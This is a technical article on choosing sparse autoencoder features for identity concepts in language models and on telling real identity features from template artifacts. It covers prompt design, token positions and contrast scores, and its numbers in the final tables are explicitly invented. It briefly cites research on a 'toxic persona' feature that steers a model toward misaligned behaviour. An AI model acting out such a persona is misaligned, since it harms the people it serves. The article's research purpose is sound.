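# Choosing sparse autoencoder features for identity concepts in language models, and telling them from template artifacts

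## Sparse autoencoders, identity concepts and the template problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It represents that activity as a sum of a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers call these units features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. People who study bias or personas use SAEs to look for features that represent an identity, such as the gender or race of a person in a text or the character the model is writing as. They usually write prompts from a few fixed sentence frames, vary the identity, and keep the features whose activity changes. But a sentence frame can activate a feature just as easily as an identity can.

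Feature 22429 at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, illustrates the template problem. It has three labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "gender and occupation identifiers", and GPT-4o mini described it as relating to identities and roles, particularly parenthood, profession and social identity. A user of the site uploaded the third label, "Self-identification noun following 'as a' or 'as an'". The two automatic labels describe an identity feature, while the user's label describes a feature for a position in a sentence that identity terms usually fill.

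Example texts would largely settle which label is right, but the entry as saved in 2026 has the notice "No Known Activations" in their place. The entry does list the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. " myself" ranks first, with a score of 1.32, and " yourself", " ourselves" and " oneself" are all in the top five. " educator" and " believer" are further down. "As a parent myself" is ordinary English, so the list slightly supports the user's label. This is weak evidence, because it concerns the feature's effect on the next word and not the text that activates it. GPT-2 is also far too old and small to be a good guide to current models, so it serves here only as an illustration.

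### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. SAE studies often take these vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 entries.

A single entry, or neuron, rarely means anything on its own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, in which a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing a direction, a particular combination of many neurons. This can work because any one stretch of text involves only a few of those things.

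An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from $\mathbf{f}$. In the version of Bricken and colleagues:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

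$W_e$ and $W_d$ are weight matrices, $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_d$, where $f_i$ is the weight on the $i$-th column.

Training minimises a cost with two parts, which for a single activation vector is:

$$\text{cost}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

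Training minimizes the average of this loss over a large set of vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the entries $j$ of the vector. The second is the sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations; a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. Without some pressure toward sparsity, an SAE with more features than input entries could copy its input perfectly and reveal nothing about it. Bricken and colleagues also hold each column of $W_d$ at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

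Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2, which include feature 22429, follow this recipe. According to their model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each has 24,576 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's suite of SAEs for its own language models, uses a $k$ of 50 or 100, and its SAEs have between 32,000 and 128,000 features.

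Under either recipe, an SAE learns whatever directions help it reconstruct activations using few active features. Neither recipe refers to meaning, so the SAE can learn a direction for a common phrase as easily as one for a religion.

### Feature, direction and concept

Papers define "feature" in different ways. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as the activation of a single SAE unit, which is a number. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), which looks for personality traits inside language models, defines it as one dimension of the SAE "or equivalently" the direction that the decoder assigns to that dimension. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, use the word for the direction and its activation together. This is the most convenient usage because it lets a feature mean a unit of the SAE, which has both an activation (how strongly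 it fires on a token) and a direction (what it adds to the model's activations).

The encoder determines what makes a feature fire and the decoder determines what the feature contributes, and the two need not match. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, compared the encoder and decoder weights of each feature in his own SAE and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. So evidence about which texts trigger a feature is not necessarily evidence about its effect on the output.

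Peng and colleagues define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have and that people describe in natural language. They call a feature interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Even very clean features only approximate this. Bricken and colleagues examined an Arabic-script feature, which they say they picked because it was easy to analyse. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it fires strongly. The feature also misses some Arabic. In a sample of random texts, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix that works like "the", and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those five.

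That example involves two measures, and an identity feature needs to score well on both. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present.

SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand. The standard method, as Peng and colleagues describe it, is to show a language model some texts on which a feature fires strongly and some on which it does not, and ask what concept the first group shares. The label therefore depends heavily on which texts the model is given. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that Neuronpedia labels "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" but that fired on heart-valve replacements in hospital discharge summaries. Both descriptions fit the texts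 they came from, but a reader who had only the label would have had no reason to pick this feature for a medical study.

The last basic quantity is density, the share of inputs on which a feature fires. Bricken and colleagues count tokens, while Danilov and colleagues count whole samples, so their densities are not comparable. Feature 22429 has a density of 0.168%, or about one token in 600. Neuronpedia's dashboard for this SAE uses texts of 128 tokens, so the same feature could fire in as many as one text in five.

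### Two senses of identity

In the first sense, an identity concept concerns people the text describes, such as a woman, a Black patient or a Muslim family. The text may state the identity or only imply it, a distinction *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) makes for race and ethnicity in medical settings. In both cases, the model's only evidence of identity is the wording. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, treat their own categories as "textual proxies" for demographic information that is contextual and largely socially constructed.

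Auditors look for such features because a model's visible output can hide what drove it. Ahsan and Wallace trained a classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white from SAE features of discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mention race. The most predictive feature fired on "African American", but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When the researchers artificially raised its activation, the models more often judged a patient to be at risk of becoming belligerent, and none of the written explanations mentioned race. Looking inside the models therefore revealed an influence that their explanations omitted. But calling this an "identity" feature could mislead, since it seems to carry associations, some of them ugly, along with the category itself.

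The second use is debiasing. Shan and Mueller wanted to remove stereotypes about who does which job while preserving the model's ability to tell which names go with which group. They did this for race and gender in Gemma-2-9B by setting selected features to zero. Zeroing the wrong features may damage the model's ability to link names to groups, or leave the stereotypes in place.

In the second sense, identity concerns who is speaking. A chat model normally answers as a default assistant, but a user can assign it a persona or ask for a story with characters. Danilov and colleagues compared these three settings in Gemma-3-4B-IT, using personas ranging from an English teacher to a dog. They report that the personas keep a core of features linked to the Assistant and that story characters lack it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to a single direction in activation space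 and reports that some natural conversations can push the model away from the Assistant end. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that steered a model towards misaligned behaviour more effectively than any other feature tested. Quotations from morally questionable characters activate this feature most strongly.

Both senses can apply in one sentence. In "As a nurse, I think", "nurse" describes a person who is also the speaker, so a feature that fires there could represent either sense or neither.

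SAEs may not be the best tool for working with identity concepts. Peng and colleagues review a comparison on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. They argue that SAEs are better at discovering concepts nobody thought to specify than at detecting known ones. Identity concepts are mostly known, so a plain classifier will probably do if the only question is whether a text concerns a woman. An SAE is more useful for finding out what else is associated with an identity, as with cocaine in the hospital notes. Even then, the search can fail. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, found no race-related features, although other tests showed that race affected the model's decisions.

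### Templates and what goes wrong with them

A template is a fixed sentence frame with a slot for the identity, such as "As a ___, I think". Templates like this are popular because they need no labelled data and let a researcher change one word while keeping everything else the same. Chat models also use a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end.

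Bias researchers knew that template wording could affect results before SAEs became popular. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) manually reworded templates from earlier bias studies without changing their meaning, then measured bias again. Across four tasks, the changes in bias scores ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. Those scores came from model outputs, so extending the result to internal features is an inference, but there is no obvious reason features would be unaffected.

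A template artifact is a feature that a researcher selects for an identity although its activation depends on the frame, token position or format of the prompt. For example, suppose a researcher looks for a "Muslim" feature by comparing "As a Muslim, I think" with ordinary web text. If the user's label for feature 22429 is correct, that feature will fire on every "As a Muslim" prompt and on almost none of the web text. It will look like a strong candidate, although it would fire just as well on "As a plumber, I think".

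A better comparison group, with the same frame and a different noun, would remove this feature. Studies of the speaker cannot always build such a group. In the dataset of Danilov and colleagues, the roleplay prompts open with "You are" and a persona while the default prompts have no such line, so the wording and the speaker change together. They treat this as a danger and use the term "surface-dependency features" for the suspected features, which track the literal phrasing of a setting instead of the setting itself. Style can also confound the comparison. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a search for features of a "Quantitative" persona that found a sensible one about citing research and statistics, but also one about mixed safety refusals. The paper suggests that contrasting prompts may cause this noise by shifting the style of the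 responses in unintended ways.

A low-signal feature fires too rarely, too weakly or too evenly across the compared groups to support any claim about identity. Danilov and colleagues discard "sporadic" features, which are active in too few samples, and "uniform" ones, which are about equally active in every setting. Very rare features may not reflect the language model. In one of their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that fired on about one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of them and suspect that training the SAE produced the cluster. More data may show that a feature looked weak only because the sample was small, but more data from the same template won't reveal a template artifact, because the artifact responds strongly and reliably to that template.

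### Three conditions for keeping a feature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for reasoning features. The conditions below are adapted from those criteria, and applying them to identity is an inference. The example is a candidate feature for "Muslim".

1. **It fires when the identity is present.** The feature should respond to "As a Muslim, I think" and also to a news report about a Muslim family. Ideally it responds when the text only implies the identity, for instance through someone who fasts during Ramadan.
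2. **It stays silent when only the frame or the word is present.** "As a plumber, I think" has the frame without the identity. A spelling list that happens to include "Muslim" has the word, but no person to whom it applies.
3. **It keeps firing when the wording changes.** "I grew up in Islam and still practise it" should work about as well as the original prompt. *From Representations to Behaviors* offers a picture of success from a neighbouring subject: its feature for conscientiousness scored 347 on conscientious responses and 31 on their opposites, and after paraphrasing the scores were 349 and 20.

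A feature that fires on the noun after "as a" would pass the first condition if all the test prompts came from the template, but it would fail the tests with the plumber and the reworded sentence. A detector for the word "Muslim" would pass the plumber test. Catching it requires the spelling list or a sentence about a Muslim that never uses the word.

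## Designing the prompts and choosing where to read the activations

A researcher can check those three conditions only if the prompts vary the identity and the wording separately. If every "Muslim" prompt has one wording and every "Christian" prompt has another, no later statistic can separate the effect of the identity from the effect of the wording.

### Identities, cues and frames

The simplest way to build such a set is to combine three lists: the identities, the cues that convey an identity, and the frames that surround the cue. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) has a good pattern to copy, although it is about what models write rather than SAE features.

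Their 15 identities combine five racial or ethnic groups with three genders. A cue can be an explicit label ("a Hispanic woman"), a structured field ("a person of gender 'female'") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). A frame can address the model directly ("You are"), ask it to think of someone in the third person, or present an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about race and gender. They wrote every combination of cue and frame in two phrasings, which makes 18 templates. With ten surnames for each racial or ethnic group, there are 1,080 prompts per writing task, 900 of which use names.

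Every identity appears in every template, so knowing the template gives no information about the identity. Statisticians call this a crossed design. A small version for an SAE study could look like this:

| Frame | Cue | Hispanic woman | White woman | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Label | You are a Hispanic woman. | You are a White woman. | You are a tall woman. |
| Direct | Structured field | You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'. | You are a person of race/ethnicity 'White' and gender 'female'. | You are a person of height 'tall' and gender 'female'. |
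| Direct | Name | You are a person named Ms. Garcia. | You are a person named Ms. Olson. | none |
| Third person | Label | Think of a Hispanic woman. | Think of a White woman. | Think of a tall woman. |
| Third person | Name | Think of a person named Ms. Garcia. | Think of a person named Ms. Olson. | none |
| Neighbour (held out) | Label | My neighbour is a Hispanic woman. | My neighbour is a White woman. | My neighbour is a tall woman. |

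Every prompt then ends with the same request, such as "Describe a typical morning."

The control column is an addition to Lutz and colleagues' design. A feature that detects any mention of race fires on the prompts about Hispanic and White women, and only the "tall woman" prompt, which mentions no race, can reveal this. The name rows have no control because nearly every surname hints at some origin.

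### What crossing removes and what it leaves

Let $a_{ij}$ be a feature's average activation on identity $i$ in frame $j$. It splits into four parts:

$$a_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is what identity $i$ adds on average over all the frames a researcher might have used, and $\beta_j$ is what frame $j$ adds regardless of identity. $\gamma_{ij}$ is any effect specific to identity $i$ in frame $j$. For an identity feature, $\alpha_i$ should differ greatly between identities.

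Now let $w_{ij}$ be the share of identity $i$'s prompts that use frame $j$. The difference between the averages for two identities is:

$$\bar a_1 - \bar a_2 = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) + \sum_j (w_{1j} - w_{2j})\,\beta_j + \sum_j (w_{1j}\gamma_{1j} - w_{2j}\gamma_{2j})$$

In a crossed design, both identities use each frame equally often, so the middle term is zero. Otherwise, differences in framing can look like differences between identities. For example, a feature might fire at strength 10 on every "As a" prompt and at zero on all others. If 80% of the Muslim prompts but only 20% of the Christian prompts use "As a", the feature's averages are 8 and 2, and the gap is due entirely to the frame. Sentences collected from the web are especially prone to this problem because people mention different identities in different kinds of sentence.

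Because of the last term, one frame isn't enough, even if every identity appears in it. Suppose a feature responds to "As a Muslim" as a stock opening for opinion pieces, but not to other mentions of Muslims. If every prompt begins "As a", the researcher can't distinguish it from a feature for Muslims. With several different frames, peculiarities like this tend to average out, and the researcher can also see that the feature responds in only one of them.

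### Pairs that differ in more than the identity

Changing the identity in a prompt can also change the prompt's grammar and length. "Asian" takes "an", while "Hispanic" takes "a". "Nonbinary person" is longer than "man", and a model will probably split "Pierrelouis" into more tokens than "Kim". In the third-person prompts of Lutz and colleagues, the closing question also changes with gender, because it asks how "he", "she" or "they" would describe themselves.

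*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for steering vectors, directions that researchers compute from the difference between two sets of prompts and add to a model's activations. Besides the intended concept, the two sets often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing, and the steering vector may encode those differences.

Their solution is based on a word-guessing game, in which each prompt lists clues to a word without naming it. To contrast "bank" with "treasury", one prompt gives the clues "money, finance, teller, account" and the other gives "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same subject area. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. The researchers then discarded lists that leaked the answer or contained a near-synonym of it, pairs whose lists differed in length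 by more than two tokens, pairs that failed a second check by GPT-4o, and near-duplicates. About 130 pairs remained.

Similar clues could evoke a religion without naming it, for example "prayer, fasting, mosque" contrasted with "prayer, fasting, church". This is an extrapolation from ordinary nouns. It is limited for racial groups because the clues would have to be stereotypes to work, so the search would find features for the stereotypes.

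Wang and colleagues also discard contrasts whose two sides a simple classifier cannot tell apart using the model's activations (an AUC below 0.70, where 0.5 is chance). This filter is sensible after the others, but on its own it would be a poor guide because a classifier can succeed by picking up differences in length or punctuation.

Deleting the concept is another common way to make a comparison prompt. In *Predictive Prompt Analysis*, Lee, Kang and Yoo (2025) looked for SAE features of code constructs such as exception handlers. Their positive prompt asks for an example of the construct, and their negative prompt is the same text without the construct's name. Comparing the two cancels features for Python code or the word "write", but the deletion makes the negative prompt shorter and vaguer. Replacing an identity term with a control word such as "tall" avoids most of this problem.

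Contrasts between whole instructions are harder to match. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* describes a search for persona features using pairs of system prompts, one encouraging a trait and the other suppressing it. For three harmful traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy), the researchers used five such pairs and 20 questions, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the answers. A second model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 50 under an encouraging prompt or above 50 under a suppressing one. They then ranked features by the ratio of their average activations on the two sets of answers, excluding features with a density above 20%. For another 240 traits, they reused contrasting answers from the Assistant Axis study.

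Most of the top features make sense. The "Poetic" contrast, for instance, yields several features about verse. The "Concise" contrast is less clean, because one instruction asks for brevity and the other for thoroughness, so the answers differ in length by design. Its top turn-averaged feature is the one about mixed safety refusals that also appeared for "Quantitative", and the same feature ranks eighth for "Theatrical". These three traits have no obvious connection beyond the procedure. The unintended stylistic shifts suggested in the paper would explain the overlap, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

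### How much the form of the cue matters

Most published persona prompts use the same few formats. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found that 30 addressed the model directly and 26 used explicit labels, while only four used names and four used interviews.

They then ran their full set on five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. All the prompts were in English. The table gives the share of self-descriptions for Hispanic personas that two of the models wrote in another language:

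| Frame and cue | OLMo-2-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Third person, label | 98.8% | 69.5% |
| Third person, structured field | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Third person, name | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Interview, label | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The persona is nominally the same in every row. A researcher who used only third-person labels and read the activations in the answers could easily select a feature for Spanish text and call it "Hispanic".

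The study also counted marked words, which are words a model uses significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (White for race, male for gender). It used a regression to estimate how each design choice affected the spread in these counts between groups. Replacing labels with names lowered the spread by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model, and replacing direct address with an interview lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0. Using the second phrasing, which for direct prompts was "Act as" instead of "You are", changed it by at most 1.0, with no statistically significant effect in any model.

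So a set with two near-paraphrases of one frame may be falsely reassuring. Small rewordings can still matter, since they greatly changed the bias scores that Seshadri and colleagues measured. Other outcomes barely depended on the prompt. In the model that best matched human survey answers, the average distance from those answers ranged only from 0.12 to 0.14 across the nine prompt types. All of these findings concern outputs from models released in 2024 and 2025, so their relevance to SAE features is an inference.

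Names can suggest an identity other than the intended one. The surnames for Black personas include Jeanbaptiste, Pierrelouis and Desir, and the models sometimes wrote about French residents, including a history enthusiast from Paris. A "Black" feature selected from those prompts might be a French-name feature. Interviews more often led a model to drop the persona and answer as an AI, so it helps to check that each frame produces the identity before comparing features.

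Frames do not always matter this much. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as giving an antonym. An earlier study by Nadaf covered three tasks and reused the same template forms across them, and Nadaf now treats that reuse as a confound. The new study has 12 tasks, no two of which share a template. Each task has eight templates, two in each of four styles: natural ("The opposite of {X} is"), symbolic ("antonym({X}) ="), question and formal.

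Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, for 56 tests per task and 4,032 across six models. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy for antonyms was 0.738 with the original template and 0.744 with the others. For the past tense it fell from 0.892 to 0.793, and for English–Spanish translation from 0.833 to 0.656. Transfer between styles was about as good as transfer within a style (0.438 against 0.424). These accuracies are from the best layer and steering strength, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works, but the vectors clearly do not depend on one wording.

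Nadaf's number of templates, variety of styles and cross-template test are worth copying for identities, but giving each identity its own templates would be a mistake. Nadaf tests whether a vector works in other templates for the same task, so each task can have its own. A search for identity features compares identities with each other, and if each had its own templates, the template would predict the identity perfectly. Crossing identities with templates prevents this.

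*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a much worse result when the format of the answer changes. It tested whether task information from one set of prompts would transfer to another. Transfer was 0% between a task that puts a word in capitals and the same task with a full stop after the answer, and also 0% between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". The two studies are compatible because Nadaf changed the wording of the question but not the answer. For identity prompts, it therefore seems safest to vary the closing request as well as the frame. If every prompt asks for a short biography, a selected feature may depend on biographies.

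### Which token to read

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. In "You are a Hispanic woman", the activations on "You are a" are the same whatever comes next. This provides a way to check the code, because any difference between identities at those tokens, apart from rounding, is a bug.

The signal should be strong at the identity word, but the token itself changes with the identity, so a feature that detects only the word "Hispanic" scores as well as one that represents Hispanic people. When a name or label covers several tokens, the last one is a reasonable place to read. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* cites a finding by Geva and colleagues that models concentrate information about a multi-token name on its final token.

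Reading the activations at a later pronoun avoids the simplest word detectors, which fire only on the identity word itself. The "I" in "As a Hispanic woman, I think" is the same token for every identity, so any difference there must come from earlier text. Lee and colleagues did something similar by reading only the lines of example code, which are identical in their positive and negative prompts. A feature found this way may still not represent meaning, since the model could carry forward only the fact that a certain word occurred. "He" and "she" also don't work when the identity is gender, because the tokens themselves differ.

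The pronoun also has to appear in every prompt. Danilov and colleagues read activations at "you" in the user's message and at "I" in the model's reply. Their requests for stories contain no "you", so when they compared stories with the other settings, they had to leave out the features that peaked on that word.

The last token of the prompt can draw on everything before it, and Nadaf reads activations there, as do Wang and colleagues. The frame can also strongly affect the activation at this token. Nadaf's templates end in an equals sign, a question mark or a word, depending on the style. The model is also about to answer at this point, so the activation probably reflects the expected answer format too. Ending every prompt with the same request at least keeps the last token constant.

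Chat models also let researchers read activations at the boundary between turns. Danilov and colleagues use five tokens there: the marker that ends the user's turn, a newline, the marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and a final newline. These tokens are the same in every prompt, and Danilov and colleagues cite evidence that activations at the final newline predict which emotion the model will express. But the tokens come after the entire user turn, including its fixed wording, so Danilov and colleagues check for surface-dependency features there.

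The best position can depend on the layer. After filtering, Danilov and colleagues had 18 features left at the final newline in layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B-IT, 83 in layer 17 and 90 in layer 22. A researcher who looked only at layer 9 might have dismissed the final newline.

For identity work, the best compromise seems to be reading activations at both the identity word and a later shared token, provided the two sets of measurements stay separate. A feature that fires only on the word is probably a word detector. If a feature also fires in the closing request, the difference between prompts at least persists after the word.

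### Combining tokens

Instead of picking one token, a researcher can combine a feature's activations over the whole text by taking the maximum, the sum or the mean. Text length affects these differently. If a feature fires only once, at strength 20, its mean is 2 in a 10-token text and 0.5 in a 40-token text, while its maximum and sum are 20 in both. If a feature fires at strength 1 on every token, its sum is 10 in the short text and 40 in the long one, while its mean and maximum stay at 1. If one identity tends to produce longer texts, the sum can therefore differ between identities just because of length. The maximum can too, because a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire strongly.

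*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares some of these methods. In one test, a judge model had to pick a text out of ten using descriptions of the text's top features. It succeeded 95.0% of the time when the features were chosen by maximum activation and 87.0% when they were chosen by summed activation. Using the maximum favours rare features tied to specific words, which help the judge recognise a text. This is a drawback when studying identity, because these features are the most likely to be word detectors.

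From reading the lists, the researchers also thought that sums captured a text's broad characteristics far more reliably. Their judge model ranked the maximum higher when it compared lists in pairs, but ranked the sum slightly higher when it compared all the methods together.

The paper's own proposal is to train an SAE on the average activation over a turn:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

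where $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn and $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. Averaging smooths away whatever changes from word to word and keeps what persists, such as topic. The resulting features won 87.9% of the paired comparisons on how completely they described a turn.

Feeding averaged activations to an ordinary SAE does not have the same effect. In the paper's test, the reconstruction error was 0.355 times the squared size of the input for averages, against 0.162 for single tokens. With an ordinary SAE, it is safer to encode each token first and then combine the feature activations.

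Averaging weakens most word detectors, but it doesn't remove an unintended change of style between two sets of answers, because style persists through a turn just as topic does. A fixed token is probably the better choice for identities that a prompt states in a word or two, while averages make more sense for a persona that shows throughout a long reply.

### Holding out whole templates

Before selecting any features, the researcher should hold out some prompts for testing, choosing them by template. Suppose 10 identities in 12 templates make 120 prompts. If the researcher holds out 24 prompts at random, nearly every template will appear in both groups, and a feature that depends on one template will do well in both selection and the test. If the researcher instead holds out two or three entire templates, with all 10 identities in each, a feature that depends on one of the remaining templates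 will do poorly in the test.

Nadaf's translation vectors show the difference. They scored 0.833 on test words in bare prompts, which left out the worked examples used in extraction but kept the same template. On other templates, the score dropped to 0.656 because a few source templates had produced weak vectors.

The held-out frames should be unlike the ones used for selection. Lutz and colleagues found that "Act as" behaved much like "You are", so selecting on one and holding out the other would be a weak test. The neighbour frame in the grid is a stronger test because it moves the identity from the addressee to someone else. However, a feature for who is speaking should fail on that frame, so a study of speakers would need a different one. It also makes sense to hold out one form of cue, such as all the names, and one type of closing request.

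Words can be held out in the same way. Wang and colleagues held out three to five related words for each target and used them only to test whether their steering vectors generalised. For a religion, the equivalent would be selecting features with "Muslim" and holding out "follower of Islam".

The number of templates limits what such a test can show. A thousand prompts built from three templates give a precise estimate for those three, but they still cover only three wordings. Held-out templates can also be used only once, because if a researcher changes the selection rule after seeing the results and tests it on the same templates, they have become part of the selection.

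## Ranking and choosing candidate features

Running the crossed prompts through the model and the SAE gives an activation for every feature on every prompt. The researcher then has to narrow tens of thousands of features to a few dozen worth a closer look. *Qwen-Scope* describes two common ways to do this. The researcher can compare each feature's average activation on two sets of prompts and keep the features with the largest differences, or search descriptions of the features written by a language model. Comparing activations takes more work, but the result is much easier to check.

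### Five contrast scores

A contrast score measures how differently a feature fires on two sets of prompts, such as prompts about a woman ($W$) and prompts about a man ($M$). The simplest is the difference of means:

$$D = \bar a_W - \bar a_M$$

Ranking features by difference in mean activation favors those with large activations. Features have different natural scales, so one that usually fires at 50 can rank above one that usually fires at 2 without being more selective. A few very strong activations can also produce a large difference even if the feature is inactive on most prompts.

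Cohen's $d$ divides the difference by the typical spread within the two groups. For groups of equal size:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_W - \bar a_M}{\sqrt{(s_W^2 + s_M^2)/2}}$$

where $s_W$ and $s_M$ are the standard deviations. This rewards consistency. Correlation, which Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, list among the usual scores, puts features in the same order when the groups are equal. The weakness of both is that a trivial difference scores highly if the activations barely vary. A feature that averages 0.03 for women and 0.02 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each group, has a $d$ of 10. Template prompts make this more likely because they are so alike.

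The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random "woman" prompt activates the feature more than a random "man" prompt, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(a_W > a_M) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_W = a_M)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. However, it gives low scores to features that cover only part of an identity. A feature that fires on 30% of the "woman" prompts and never on the "man" prompts gets only 0.65, because most comparisons are ties at zero.

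For such features, the ratio of firing frequencies works better:

$$R = \frac{p_W}{p_M}$$

where $p_W$ and $p_M$ are the shares of prompts on which the feature fires. It rewards exclusivity and ignores strength. If a feature never fires on the "man" prompts, the ratio is infinite, so researchers often add a small constant to the counts.

This ratio is unstable for rare features, while ranking by raw firing frequency favors features that are always on. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports both problems with SAEs for small Pythia models. The features ranked highest by frequency all had "the" as their top token. The twelve features initially ranked as most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to test them.

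*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026), a study of protein sequences, counts the sequences in which a feature fires and compares the count with what a random draw from both sets would give. It then requires the feature to fire in at least 5% of the positive sequences before ranking it by "LOR", presumably the log odds ratio. It also drops features that usually peak within two positions of the edge of a sequence, because those peaks probably come from cutting the sequence out of a longer one. A similar rule for identity prompts could drop features that always peak on the first word of the template.

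The last score comes from a regression, which can account for other differences between prompts:

$$a_n = \mu + \delta\,w_n + \beta_{t(n)} + \theta\,\ell_n + \varepsilon_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation on prompt $n$, and $w_n$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. $\beta_{t(n)}$ is the effect of the prompt's template, $\ell_n$ is its length, and $\varepsilon_n$ is the residual. The score is either $\delta$, the difference in activation between identities after controlling for template and length, or $\delta$ divided by its standard error. The mortgage audit in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* also used regression with controls.

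If a template appears only with women, regression can't separate its effect from that of gender. Guo and colleagues group prompts by task, answer and length in tokens, and compare prompts only within each group, rather than adding controls. They found that comparing prompts across all groups together would mostly have measured differences in answer and length.

All five scores measure association. A researcher who plans to change the model's behaviour can instead rank features by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much intervening on each feature would change the output.

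### Three invented features

The numbers below are made up. Each is a feature's activation on one prompt.

| Template | A, woman | A, man | B, woman | B, man | C, woman | C, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A looks like what a researcher wants. Feature B responds strongly to a woman in template 1 but hardly at all elsewhere. Feature C responds to template 1 regardless of identity.

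With one prompt per cell, C's difference of means is zero. But if 75% of the "woman" prompts and 25% of the "man" prompts use template 1, C averages $0.75 \times 8 = 6$ for women and $0.25 \times 8 = 2$ for men, a difference of 4 caused entirely by the template imbalance. The next table uses the balanced prompts for A and B and the unbalanced ones for C. The firing ratios for A and B include an extra 0.5 in both the firing and silent prompt counts for each group.

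| Score | A | B | C, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5.5 | 5.75 | 4 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 11 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ratio of firing frequencies | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Regression coefficient with template controls | 5.5 | 5.75 | 0 |

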